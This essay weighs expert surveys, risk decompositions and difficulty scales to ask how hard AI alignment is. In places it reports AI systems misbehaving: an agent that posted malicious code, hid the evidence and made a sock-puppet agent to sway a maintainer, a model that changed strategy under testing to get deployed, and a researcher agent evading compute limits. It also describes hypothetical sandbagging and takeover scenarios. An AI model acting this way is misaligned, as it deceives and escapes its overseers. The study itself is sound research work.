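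Because the survey gives both ratings, readers can see why an area ranks where it does. The combined score needs more caution. Only nine people rated oversight and monitoring, and only four rated tests of AI's hacking abilities. On a five-point scale, an area that matters a thousand times more than another can score at most five times as high. And if the specialists who think an area most important also think it hopeless, multiplying the averages causes the same error as in the example of the two puzzles in a box.

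### Who takes the survey

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts could reach took its 2023 survey. If worried researchers were more likely to take part, the results would exaggerate how many researchers think alignment is important. Among respondents, 54% called it very important. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the share among all researchers invited would be 37%. If they were three times as likely, it would be 28%.

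A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* thought even a twofold effect from bias in who responded would be surprising, because the invitation described the survey as being about progress in AI. In the comments on *2022 AI expert survey results*, a member of the survey team said they had no data on this kind of bias. Another researcher suggested comparing respondents with non-respondents.

In 2023, the team compared public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Most characteristics the team checked had no statistically significant link to forecasts about AI, although women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad.

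AI Impacts has other evidence that worried people don't dominate the results. It offered everyone $50 and did not mention risk in the invitation. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit because they saw questions about extinction. Only about 10% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about these effects little or very little gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, the same as respondents overall.

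These are good replies to the charge that activists produced the 5% figure, but they apply much less to the ratings of difficulty. The public data could help here too, because if people who had barely thought about the subject also tended to call alignment hard, the 57% could not be due to a committed minority.

### Who stays for the whole argument

Even a perfectly representative survey would not give 1,300 independent opinions, because researchers read the same papers and talk to each other. Suppose that everyone's estimate of some quantity is equally unreliable, and that the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The average of n estimates is then only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

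n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is just 0.05, surveying 1,300 researchers is about as informative as surveying 20 independent ones. Surveying another 10,000 would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent researchers can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 20.

The economist Philip Trammell has pointed out that people who find an argument unconvincing tend to stop following it early, so the people who know it best are mostly people it convinced. Suppose 1,000 people begin a five-step argument that alignment is important and hard, and at each step 20% of those remaining find it weak and turn to something else. About 330 reach the end (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A survey of everyone who knows the whole argument would find them all convinced, although two-thirds of those who started were not. Those who left would seldom write rebuttals, because they would be busy with other things.

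This would happen whether the argument was good or bad, so agreement among experts on an argument is weaker evidence than it seems, particularly when the argument is long.

Career choice has a similar effect. People who think alignment is trivial have little reason to spend years on it, so AE Studio's respondents probably included few of them, even if they are common elsewhere. Someone who thinks alignment is impossible may also leave the field, perhaps to campaign for a halt to AI development. Surveys of authors at AI conferences may instead underrepresent the people most afraid of advanced AI, who may not want to help build it.

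### Whether time spent on the problem is evidence

The usual reply is that people who have spent years on a problem know more about it. Only people interested in bridges become structural engineers, but few would ignore their views on bridges for that reason. If outsiders think alignment is easy because they have never tried it, it would be a mistake to give their opinions as much weight as researchers' opinions.

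Researchers who have thought or learned less about AI risk tend to be less concerned about it, but surveys don't show whether learning more would worry them or whether they haven't learned more because they aren't worried. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median 9% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little. They note that thinking about a topic presumably improves people's predictions, but people may think about it because they are already concerned. A 2025 survey of 111 AI experts asked how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety and how they responded to arguments about the dangers of AI. The least concerned were also the least familiar with the ideas.

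To choose between these explanations, we would need to know how hard researchers thought alignment was before they entered the field. If they expected it to be fairly easy and changed their minds after several methods failed, their experience is evidence that it is hard. If they already thought it was hard, their agreement mostly reflects who joined. Following the same people over time would help. In 2022 AI Impacts took a step towards this by inviting everyone who had completed its 2016 survey, or a similar one from 2019, to answer again.

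Some changes of mind are especially informative because they go against a person's interests. An alignment researcher who concludes that the problem will be solved without special effort weakens the case for their own job, as does a researcher at an AI company who decides that its systems can't be made safe. The reasons for the change are more useful than the new rating. If a researcher explains which methods they tried and how each one failed, other people can check the account without knowing why the researcher joined the field.

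## What expert probabilities of catastrophe contain

Many AI researchers sum up their views in a single number, the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, often called p(doom). The number depends on how hard they think alignment is, but also on their views about how soon powerful AI will arrive, how much effort will go into safety, who will deploy risky systems, and what counts as doom. Readers therefore can't tell from the number alone how hard a researcher thinks alignment is.

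Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists several experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–20%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios points out that "doom" covers people using AI to make weapons as well as AI slipping out of control. An AI that helps a terrorist design a virus may be doing exactly what its user intends, so someone could think alignment is trivial and still put the chance of doom at 25%.

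People also count different outcomes as catastrophes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly 10% of the world's population but people could eventually recover, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. Under these definitions, a plague that killed a billion people might be only catastrophic, while a permanent dictatorship would be existential even if everyone survived.

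An expert's probability of catastrophe also depends on the period it covers. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton as giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years and a more than 50% chance of "the existential threat", with no deadline. Hinton may have changed his mind, but a person could consistently believe both, because the second figure also includes the risk after 20 years.

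### Same difficulty, different totals

Suppose an AI takeover requires four steps: powerful AI arrives before some deadline, its developers fail to align it, someone deploys it anyway, and nobody can stop it afterwards. The table gives invented estimates from four people. Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| | AI arrives in time | Developers fail to align it | Someone deploys it | Nobody stops it | Total |
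|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 50% | 80% | 70% | 25% |
| Ben | 40% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 2.4% |
| Chloe | 20% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 4.5% |
| Dan | 90% | 9% | 80% | 70% | 4.5% |

Ana and Ben agree about alignment, but Ana's total probability of catastrophe is ten times Ben's. Chloe's probability that developers will fail at alignment is ten times Dan's, yet their totals are the same. Someone who saw only the totals would think that Ana and Ben disagreed about alignment and that Chloe and Dan agreed.

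A low estimate may therefore have nothing to do with alignment. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman calls it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone. His main reason is that nobody has shown that AI can keep improving itself without human help. He compares such self-improvement to making life in a laboratory, where chemists can produce many of a cell's components but can't get them to sustain one another. If he is right, superintelligence is further off than many people think, but we still need to know how hard it is to align in case he is wrong.

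### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the fullest attempt to break such a probability into parts. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that misaligned AI will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. It divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

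| Premise | Probability | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% | Timelines |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | Incentives |
| 3. It is much harder to build such AI so that it won't seek power in unintended ways than to build a version that will but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | Difficulty |
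| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Deployment |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Society's response |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Stakes |

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%.

The first figure is Carlsmith's forecast of AI progress, which draws on earlier research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. He doesn't defend it in detail and invites readers to substitute their own. He supports the second figure by arguing that the abilities to plan and to understand the world help with many tasks people want AI to do, and may emerge in advanced systems whether or not anyone wants them. His 20% doubt comes mainly from the possibility that collections of specialized systems could do the same work.

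Most of his evidence about difficulty concerns the third premise. It includes the worries that a system can score well in training without having the intended aims, that people may be unable to predict a system much more capable than they are, and that such a system may recognize tests and behave well in them.

Carlsmith gives an example of that last problem. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms and wanted to stop them from evolving to reproduce faster. He measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test and stop reproducing during it. When Ofria randomized the test conditions to make them harder to recognize, the organisms evolved to reproduce faster only some of the time, so some still passed the test.

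On the other hand, Carlsmith thinks that training strongly against any power-seeking developers can see may help a great deal. He also expects ordinary testing to expose many problems, and thinks successful deception is a fairly specific behaviour that might not be common.

He gives the third premise only a 40% chance even though he thinks it will be "very difficult" to build an AI that would never seek unintended power in any situation, so the figure does not imply optimism about alignment. The premise covers only the situations the AI would actually meet, which developers can partly control by monitoring it or limiting what it can do. It also compares aligned systems with misaligned ones, so if misaligned systems looked too dangerous for anyone to want, the premise could be false even if alignment were extremely hard.

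Carlsmith also lists the "stakes of error" as a source of difficulty. A collapsed bridge does limited harm, but a misaligned AI could copy itself and become harder to stop, like an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory. Developers would then have less room for trial and error, which is a real difficulty of the same kind as having only one critical try. He adds that a facility storing a virus able to kill nearly everyone would need much stricter safety standards than a bridge. That comparison adds little to the case for the third premise, because the premise already requires that the AI not seek unintended power in any situation it meets, regardless of how much damage it could do.

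The last three premises depend much more on what people do. For the fourth, Carlsmith expects less responsible developers to use risky systems and pressure others to follow, but he allows that earlier accidents may make people more careful. He also notes that people become more cautious as the consequences of failure get worse, so higher stakes can lower the probability of a disaster without making the technology easier to build safely.

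On the fifth premise, he points out that $1 trillion of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so the world might still recover control. He says he hasn't thought much about the sixth. Someone who thought that a future run by AI had an even chance of being good might give it a probability of 50%, which would cut the total to 2.7%. If a second human civilization were safe elsewhere, the probability of the sixth premise could fall almost to zero, but that of the third would hardly change.

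### Changing the difficulty premise

If we keep Carlsmith's other figures and change only the third, the total changes in proportion:

| Chance that alignment is much harder | Total risk by 2070 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% |
| 40% (Carlsmith) | 5.1% |
| 80% | 10.3% |
| 100% | 12.8% |

A reader who was certain that alignment was much harder, but agreed with Carlsmith about everything else, would put the risk at only 13%. Many people with a higher p(doom) must also disagree with him about something else.

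This calculation probably understates the effect of difficulty, because difficulty also affects the fourth and fifth premises. If alignment is nearly impossible, developers can't fix the problem after the first accident, and similar failures will keep happening. Someone who believed that might put the third premise at 100% and raise the next two to 90% each. With Carlsmith's original figures for timelines, incentives and stakes, their total would be 40%.

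In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. In his note about the change, he didn't say which premises he had revised. Greater difficulty could explain the whole increase if the third premise rose from 40% to at least 78%. Faster AI progress would not be enough by itself, since even a 100% chance of the first premise would bring the total to only 7.9%. But smaller increases in several premises could also explain the revision, so it isn't clear evidence that he had come to think alignment was harder.

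Carlsmith was also far from certain of the original 5%. When he tried low and high figures for each premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

### Does multiplying make the risk look too small?

The main objection to this method is that almost any conclusion looks unlikely if someone divides it into enough steps. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. If six premises should each get 95% but a cautious writer gives each one 80%, the product falls from 74% to 26%.

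People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful. In a careless world, there is a 90% chance of a trillion-dollar AI failure, and a 90% chance that such a failure leads to a takeover. In a careful world, both chances are 10%. Each averages 50%, so someone might multiply them and get 25%. But a trillion-dollar failure would be strong evidence that the world was careless. The correct answer is

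0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 41%

Carlsmith accepts that these biases are possible, but replies that some events require many things to happen, and that people who estimate the final result directly may forget this. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

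He also agrees that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases.

The objection weakens the 5% more than it weakens the estimate of difficulty. Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise may be wrong, but multiplying it by other probabilities to get the 5% doesn't lower it. Anyone who mainly wants to know how hard he thinks alignment is can use the 40% and his reasons for it, and ignore the 5%.

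### The same problem with more effort

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated the risk of an AI takeover under plans that assume different amounts of political will. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he put the risk at 7% under Plan A, which assumes international coordination and heavy investment in safety, and at 75% under Plan E, which assumes almost no dedicated effort.

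The risk is more than ten times higher under Plan E than under Plan A, although the technical problem is the same. Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, says this is because risk is "very elastic to how much people try". If only Plans A and E were possible, someone who gave Plan A a 90% chance would put the overall risk at 14%, and someone who gave it a 10% chance would put it at 68%. An election could move a person from one estimate to the other without any news about alignment.

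We can infer more about difficulty from the two estimates together than from either alone. If Greenblatt thought alignment was trivial, he would expect a low risk even under Plan E. If he thought it was hopeless, he would expect extra research to hardly help, and Plan A to be safe only if it stopped development. His figures suggest that the problem is on the steep part of the logistic curve, where effort makes a large difference. But some of the drop in risk under Plan A may come from restraining reckless developers, which requires no progress on alignment.

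David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. His reasons concerned the difficulty of alignment. According to Transformer, he found current models better aligned than he had expected and was optimistic about using AI to supervise more capable AI. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, warns that the field is still working "on easy mode" because its models aren't really superhuman yet. Both are talking about the technical problem, so new experiments could help settle which of them is right.

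### Warnings from 2026

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He said the risk from present models was low. Gaydio reported that he worried AI would build smarter versions of itself, which he said "is happening faster than we thought". That is a reason to expect dangerous systems sooner, with less time for alignment, but it doesn't mean alignment will take more work.

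He also said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control, which is more direct evidence about how difficult alignment is. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard the company has tried to find a plan. Hubinger gives his technical reasons in his essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, and a reader can judge them without knowing his 10% estimate.

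In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that many people will mistake a stated probability of AI catastrophe for an expert measurement. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. The warning about precision is fair, and Axios notes that researchers may say 10% simply to express great uncertainty. But replacing the number with "a serious risk" would only make the claim vaguer. Carlsmith also asks readers to hold his numbers lightly, but he gives them because they make it easier to see where people disagree.

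In November, Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge and that a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. He thought many people would probably die, but his definition of takeover doesn't require deaths, so his figures aren't directly comparable with Hubinger's. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano called the three-year risk "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible, and that he hoped governments would slow it down.

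Days later, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. Without a slowdown, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, these figures imply a more than 30% chance of a takeover once superintelligence exists. That conditional figure is a better guide than the total risk to how hard he thinks control would be. If he had put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in thirty, the same view of control would have given a total one-tenth as high.

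Much of Christiano's alarm was about speed and security. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. Klainerman had seen many results of the same kind and remained sceptical that AI could improve itself without people. Christiano also said that unsophisticated intruders had recently broken into the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic. If a company slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its work and get ahead. Better security would reduce that danger, but it would not make alignment easier.

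But Christiano also had reasons that bear directly on difficulty, whatever the stakes. One was the gap between earning high scores and pursuing the intended aims. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes his example, a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which an agent running Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to complete a task. The agent then hid the evidence and created a second agent, which posed as a user to persuade the software's maintainer that the request was reasonable.

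Christiano also said in the interview that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The odds that at least one approach works could still be better than even. If three approaches each had a 40% chance of working, and those chances were independent, there would be a 78% chance that at least one worked. But having three would hardly help if they all depended on the same mistaken assumption.

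A conditional claim can leave out some of the other ingredients. In September, Christiano wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently. Bensinger and colleagues similarly expect human extinction if researchers build it with anything like current methods. Neither claim depends on when superintelligence arrives. But neither indicates how much work better methods would take, so someone could agree with both whether they thought those methods were one year away or fifty.

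## Estimates by comparison with past projects

One way to estimate how much work better methods would take is to compare alignment with problems people have already worked on. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the best-known comparison in a 2023 Twitter thread. His scale, which Hubinger and Dickens both use, runs from trivial to impossible, with three landmarks in between: the steam engine, the Apollo programme that landed people on the moon, and P versus NP. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. Olah drew curves over the scale to show how likely people think each degree of difficulty is.

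Anthropic's probability curve for the difficulty of alignment peaks between the steam engine and Apollo, with a second peak near impossible. Hubinger puts alignment in the Apollo range, while Yudkowsky and others at MIRI put it closer to P versus NP. A curve with two peaks is hard to summarize in one number. For example, someone who gives Apollo a 70% chance and impossible a 30% chance has an average somewhere around P versus NP, a level of difficulty to which they give no probability.

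The Apollo program cost roughly $200 billion in today's money, which rich countries could afford again. If alignment is more like P versus NP, spending that much on it might achieve very little.

### Total effort or kind of problem

Olah's informal thread did not specify what the scale measures. The obvious candidate is total effort, and in early 2026 Roger Dearnaley, who has followed alignment research since 2009, tried to estimate it in person-years for each landmark.

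| Project | What the estimate covers | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engines, about 1700–1900 | Only people working mainly on safety | 15,000–30,000 |
| Apollo | All the rocketry that led to it, outside the Soviet programme | About 3.5 million |
| P versus NP, since 1971 | Mathematicians' work on the problem | 3,000–6,000 so far |
| Alignment, since 2001 | Anyone spending over a quarter of their time on AI safety, counted pro rata | 3,600–27,000 so far |

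P versus NP has so far taken less than 0.2% of the work that Apollo took. Dearnaley guesses that solving it will take 6,000 to 60,000 person-years in total, though he admits the guess is very arbitrary. That is about as much work as steam-engine safety took, even though P versus NP is two places further along the difficulty scale.

He concludes that the scale measures effort only up to Apollo. Beyond that, it measures how much a problem depends on a new way of thinking, which a government can't buy by hiring more people. So someone who places alignment at "Apollo" and someone who places it at "P versus NP" may agree about the amount of work but disagree about whether extra staff would help. The second person thinks the new staff would mostly repeat the same mistakes.

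The first two rows of the table also cover different things, because Dearnaley found it hard to separate making a rocket safe from making it reach its destination. If safety was, hypothetically, a tenth of the work on rockets, the comparable number for Apollo would be 350,000, and the gap between the two landmarks would shrink from over 100-fold to between 12- and 23-fold.

Dearnaley expects alignment to resemble air or nuclear safety, where engineers add one precaution after another and patch the holes they find. In cryptography, by contrast, a single discovery can decide whether a system is secure. He can't rule out that alignment needs a theory nobody has yet, as air safety needed an understanding of how fluids flow. People who think alignment is about as hard as P versus NP tend to believe that it needs such a theory and that most alignment research so far has been wasted or only preliminary.

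### How much depends on the fraction done

Language models produced many of Dearnaley's numbers. Anthropic's Claude Opus made rough estimates for steam engines, Apollo and P versus NP. The steam-engine estimate includes 500 to 1,500 boiler inspectors over 45 years. If all of them had worked full time for the whole period, they alone would account for 22,500 to 67,500 person-years, so the estimated total of 15,000 to 30,000 person-years only works if many were part-time or their numbers grew late in the period.

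The alignment figure combines several estimates from Claude and ChatGPT, most of them based on one survey of the field's growth. One of ChatGPT's ranges was 12,000 to 26,000 person-years, while one of Claude's was 5,300 to 8,700. Dearnaley found no clear reason for the difference. He took the lowest minimum and the highest maximum, then added 100 to 1,200 person-years for relevant work on how neural networks learn. The low end of the result, 3,600, makes little sense. Claude had estimated 5,000 to 7,500 under a stricter definition of a safety researcher, and a broader definition should count more people. The forum commenter's figure of about 50 person-years was far lower because it counted only 20 researchers working half-time for five years.

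Dearnaley then compares alignment with steam-engine safety and rocketry after the same amount of work. Steam-engine safety reached 3,600 person-years in about 1870, when engineers had good safety valves and physicists were still working out thermodynamics. It reached 27,000 around 1900, when the job was nearly or entirely finished. Few alignment researchers would say their own field is that close to finished, so Dearnaley thinks alignment is probably harder than making steam engines safe. Rocketry had taken 27,000 person-years by about 1954, when most informed people would have said that a moon landing was decades or generations away. He thinks alignment is further along than that, and therefore probably easier than Apollo.

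One of his reasons is that investors are already betting heavily that companies can build and control human-level AI, whereas nobody had made a similar bet on moon rockets in 1954. This is weak evidence about alignment, because investors can make money from AI systems for years even if nobody knows how to align more capable versions.

He puts the work at about 10% done, or perhaps 20% leaving out the more routine part. Dividing the work so far by the fraction done gives the total:

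total = work so far / fraction done

The lowest total these figures allow is 3,600/0.2, or 18,000 person-years, and the highest is 27,000/0.1, or 270,000. Other fractions give very different totals:

| Fraction done | If 3,600 so far | If 10,000 so far | If 27,000 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7,200 | 20,000 | 54,000 |
| 20% | 18,000 | 50,000 | 135,000 |
| 10% | 36,000 | 100,000 | 270,000 |
| 1% | 360,000 | 1 million | 2.7 million |
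| 0.1% | 3.6 million | 10 million | 27 million |

The count of past work is uncertain by a factor of 7.5, but the fraction completed could be wrong by much more. Alignment would need as much work as Apollo if the field were between 0.1% and 0.8% of the way there, and the count of person-years doesn't rule that out. Dearnaley calls the 10% a gut feeling. Estimating that fraction also requires some idea of how big the whole job is, which is what the formula is supposed to calculate. If the P versus NP camp is right that most of the work so far was wasted, the fraction is close to zero and the formula gives no useful total.

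Dearnaley reached the 10% by going through the problems that worried researchers in 2022 and judging that some don't apply to language models and that researchers have made headway on others. A reader who disagrees can argue about those problems one at a time, which is more productive than arguing about the comparison with boiler inspectors.

Because the field is growing, an error in the fraction of work done affects the finishing date less than the total. At the recent growth rate of about 20% a year, cumulative work grows at about the same rate, so a field that is 20% done would finish in about 9 years, one that is 10% done in about 13, and one that is 1% done in about 25. A tenfold mistake about difficulty therefore moves the date by less than 13 years, provided the growth continues and a person-year stays equally productive. One reader objected that researchers now achieve far more in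 a year than Victorian engineers did. Dearnaley replied that he had based the 10% mostly on progress in the last five years, which already benefits from modern tools.

The person-years that went into boilers and rockets don't depend on the stakes of alignment, and would be the same if a second human civilization were safe elsewhere. The estimate of how much of alignment is done is less secure, because it depends on a standard of success. Dearnaley expects a long final stage in which researchers know what to do but keep reducing the chance of failure until it is no longer insane to bet humanity's future on the result. That stage is long because of the stakes. Engineers on past projects stopped reducing the risk much earlier. Apollo reached the moon's surface on six of its seven attempts, and three of its 33 astronauts died. If people would accept a one in seven chance of failure from a superintelligence,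 alignment might already be well over 10% done. A fair comparison has to apply the same failure rate to both projects.

Dearnaley also suspects that stakes affect people's judgment more directly. He argues that humans evolved to be wary of clever strangers, so they instinctively assume a superintelligence would be extremely hard to control. He offers no experiment to support this, and the instinct could be correct.

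### Comparing views by alignment tax

The alignment tax compares the cost of an aligned system with that of an unaligned one, so it doesn't require an estimate of total person-years. One mapping assigns a tax of 1.1 to 1.5 to the AI laboratories' view of the problem, meaning that an aligned system costs 10–50% more, and a tax of 2 or more to MIRI's view. In the terms of Dafoe's research agenda, the laboratories' view would be the medium case and MIRI's the hard one.

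These ratios leave out the size of the underlying project. A tax of 1.2 adds $200 million to a $1 billion system and $20 billion to a $100 billion one. The tax could therefore stay constant while the alignment work grew a hundredfold, and a laboratory that called it low would be right about the ratio but wrong about the total amount. A ratio also suggests that developers can get an aligned system by spending more, which people who expect to need a new theory deny. For a given AI and failure rate, the tax doesn't depend on how much is at stake, although fewer companies might choose to pay it if the stakes were lower.

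### Ten levels of difficulty

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, a 2023 essay by Sammy Martin, replaces Olah's historical landmarks with techniques. Each level is a world in which a certain technique is enough to align AI powerful enough to transform society, and weaker techniques are not. A follow-up a year later, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, describes what developers should expect to see in each world. Put together, the two essays make these predictions:

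| Level | What would be enough | What developers would see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training and instructions | Even superhuman systems do the common-sense version of what people ask |
| 2–3 | Careful training on people's ratings (2), with ratings from AI for cases people miss (3) | Systems learn slightly wrong goals or game their scores without hiding it, and quick patches usually work |
| 4–5 | AI help in supervising work that people can't check alone (4), and in inventing better supervision (5) | Systems behave well whenever someone could catch them at once, and cheat when nobody could |
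| 6 | Tools that detect deception inside the network | Systems behave well for a long time while waiting for a chance to pursue another goal |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain | Systems also resist retraining, for example by sabotaging their own performance |
| 8–10 | A theory worked out in advance (8), a replacement for deep learning (9), or nothing (10) | Methods work on weaker systems and then suddenly fail on stronger ones |

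The follow-up gives a real example from the easy end. An automated AI researcher tried to get around limits on its computing time and to download software it wasn't allowed to use. It didn't try to exploit gaps in its supervision, and its developers noticed the violations.

The examples for the middle levels are imaginary. At level 4 or 5, an assistant called Helper always tells the truth when someone can check. When asked whether a new economic policy will cut the budget deficit, it gives the answer its supervisor would like to hear, because nobody will discover the lie until the policy takes effect. At level 6, an AI that schedules factory work does its job excellently while quietly looking for weaknesses in the network. It passes up small gains because it is waiting for a large one. At level 7, a chess program secretly wants to keep its pawns. Whenever training pushes it towards sacrificing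 them, it deliberately blunders elsewhere so that training corrects the blunders instead.

In 2024, the follow-up's only evidence for the middle levels came from staged tests. Testers told OpenAI's o1-preview to pursue a goal above all else, and the model chose a different strategy during testing so that people would deploy it. The testers had supplied the goal, so this showed that such behaviour was possible, but not how often it would arise by itself. The Claude agent in Christiano's 2026 example, which hid the evidence of its own malicious code, looks more like level 4 than level 2.

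These predictions make the scale easier to test than Olah's, but good behaviour is poor evidence for choosing between levels. Suppose a system has a 95% chance of passing every behavioural test if level 3 is true and a 90% chance if level 6 is. If the two levels seemed equally likely beforehand, passing every test would shift the odds to only about 1.06 to 1 in favour of level 3. Years of steady progress on weak systems fit level 8 as well as level 3, since the difference appears only when systems become much more capable. Failures are more informative, because if developers catch a system cheating, fix it, and find that the fix still works in the next two generations, level 8 becomes less likely.

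The levels rank techniques by how much difficulty they can handle, and higher levels don't always take more work. Martin accepts that reading a network's internal workings (level 6) may turn out to be much easier than supervising AI with AI (level 4). ReLU was a missing insight that took one line of code, which shows that a level can be a poor predictor of effort. The scale is also only an ordering. Martin sees big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8, so we can't meaningfully average two people's levels or call level 8 twice as hard as level 4.

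Martin defines difficulty as the effort needed to make AI behave as people want, well enough to deal with the risks from unaligned AI. This standard of success depends on the stakes. If misaligned AI could do little harm, ordinary training might be enough, even if the systems were exactly the same. The essay also considers a stricter standard, under which a technique should keep working however intelligent the system becomes, whatever the stakes. A third standard requires only an aligned AI capable enough to reduce the danger from others, perhaps by doing alignment research. Someone could consistently put alignment at level 3 by this standard and level 8 by the stricter one, so a level means little unless they say which standard they used.

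The essay distinguishes technical difficulty from overall danger. People can misuse an aligned AI no matter how easy it was to align, so if alignment is easy, misuse makes up a larger share of the remaining risk.

### Are famous problems harder?

Placing alignment next to P versus NP relies on the common assumption that a famous unsolved problem must be unusually hard. Recent mathematics gives a way to check this. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 had been solved in six months, mostly by AI or by people working closely with it, which is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. They included the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the pattern of the prime numbers that had been open since 1859 and was perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics.

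AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that, before AI, notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half were still open a century after someone proposed them. At that rate, people would resolve about 21 of 100 open problems in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, and about a third of one problem in six months. The recent rate was nearly 100 times higher. The pre-AI data also fit a constant chance of success each year, so a conjecture open for a century was about as likely to be resolved in the next year as a new one. These findings may be biased because the list came from Wikipedia and includes only conjectures that people remembered.

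To learn whether famous problems tend to be harder, we also need the solution rate for obscure problems. Some evidence comes from October, when OpenAI released a model's results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model completely solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The results covered 90 of the problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which language models ranked by importance, based partly on fame and practical impact.

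The model had results on at least 18% of the important problems it tried. OpenAI may not have given it all 500, but the share is 18% if it tried all of them and higher if it tried fewer. For the remaining problems the share was only 7–8%, so the model had results on important problems at least twice as often as on the others.

This doesn't mean that importance makes a problem easy. OpenAI may have put more effort into famous problems, and at least one major result about the prime numbers didn't come from its standard procedure. Famous problems also have a large literature of methods that a model can combine, and special cases that count as results in their own right. ProofAtlas lists 243 of its 500 problems as open but partly solved. Still, if prominence were a reliable sign of difficulty, we would expect the opposite gap.

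Announced successes can also mislead. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that companies announce successes and not failures, which leaves "a numerator without a denominator". To supply a denominator, they chose 68 problems for their interest and difficulty from 652 open ones that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or collected, and allowed five models $300 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. These problems, chosen partly for difficulty, were much more resistant than the famous ones in djbinder's list. Mathematicians' judgment of difficulty may therefore be a better guide than fame, though the different budgets and models make the comparison rough.

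Experts have more trouble judging what kind of problem they face. OpenAI's model proved that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern the spacing of the primes, can't lie in the outer part of the region where people had been unable to rule them out. One mathematician said that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Yet Leech and colleagues report that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Until somebody solves a problem, people may be unable to tell whether it needs a new theory or a clever combination of old methods. This should make them less confident in rating alignment as hard as P versus NP because it seems to need a paradigm shift, and also in rejecting that rating because nobody has yet seen the need for one.

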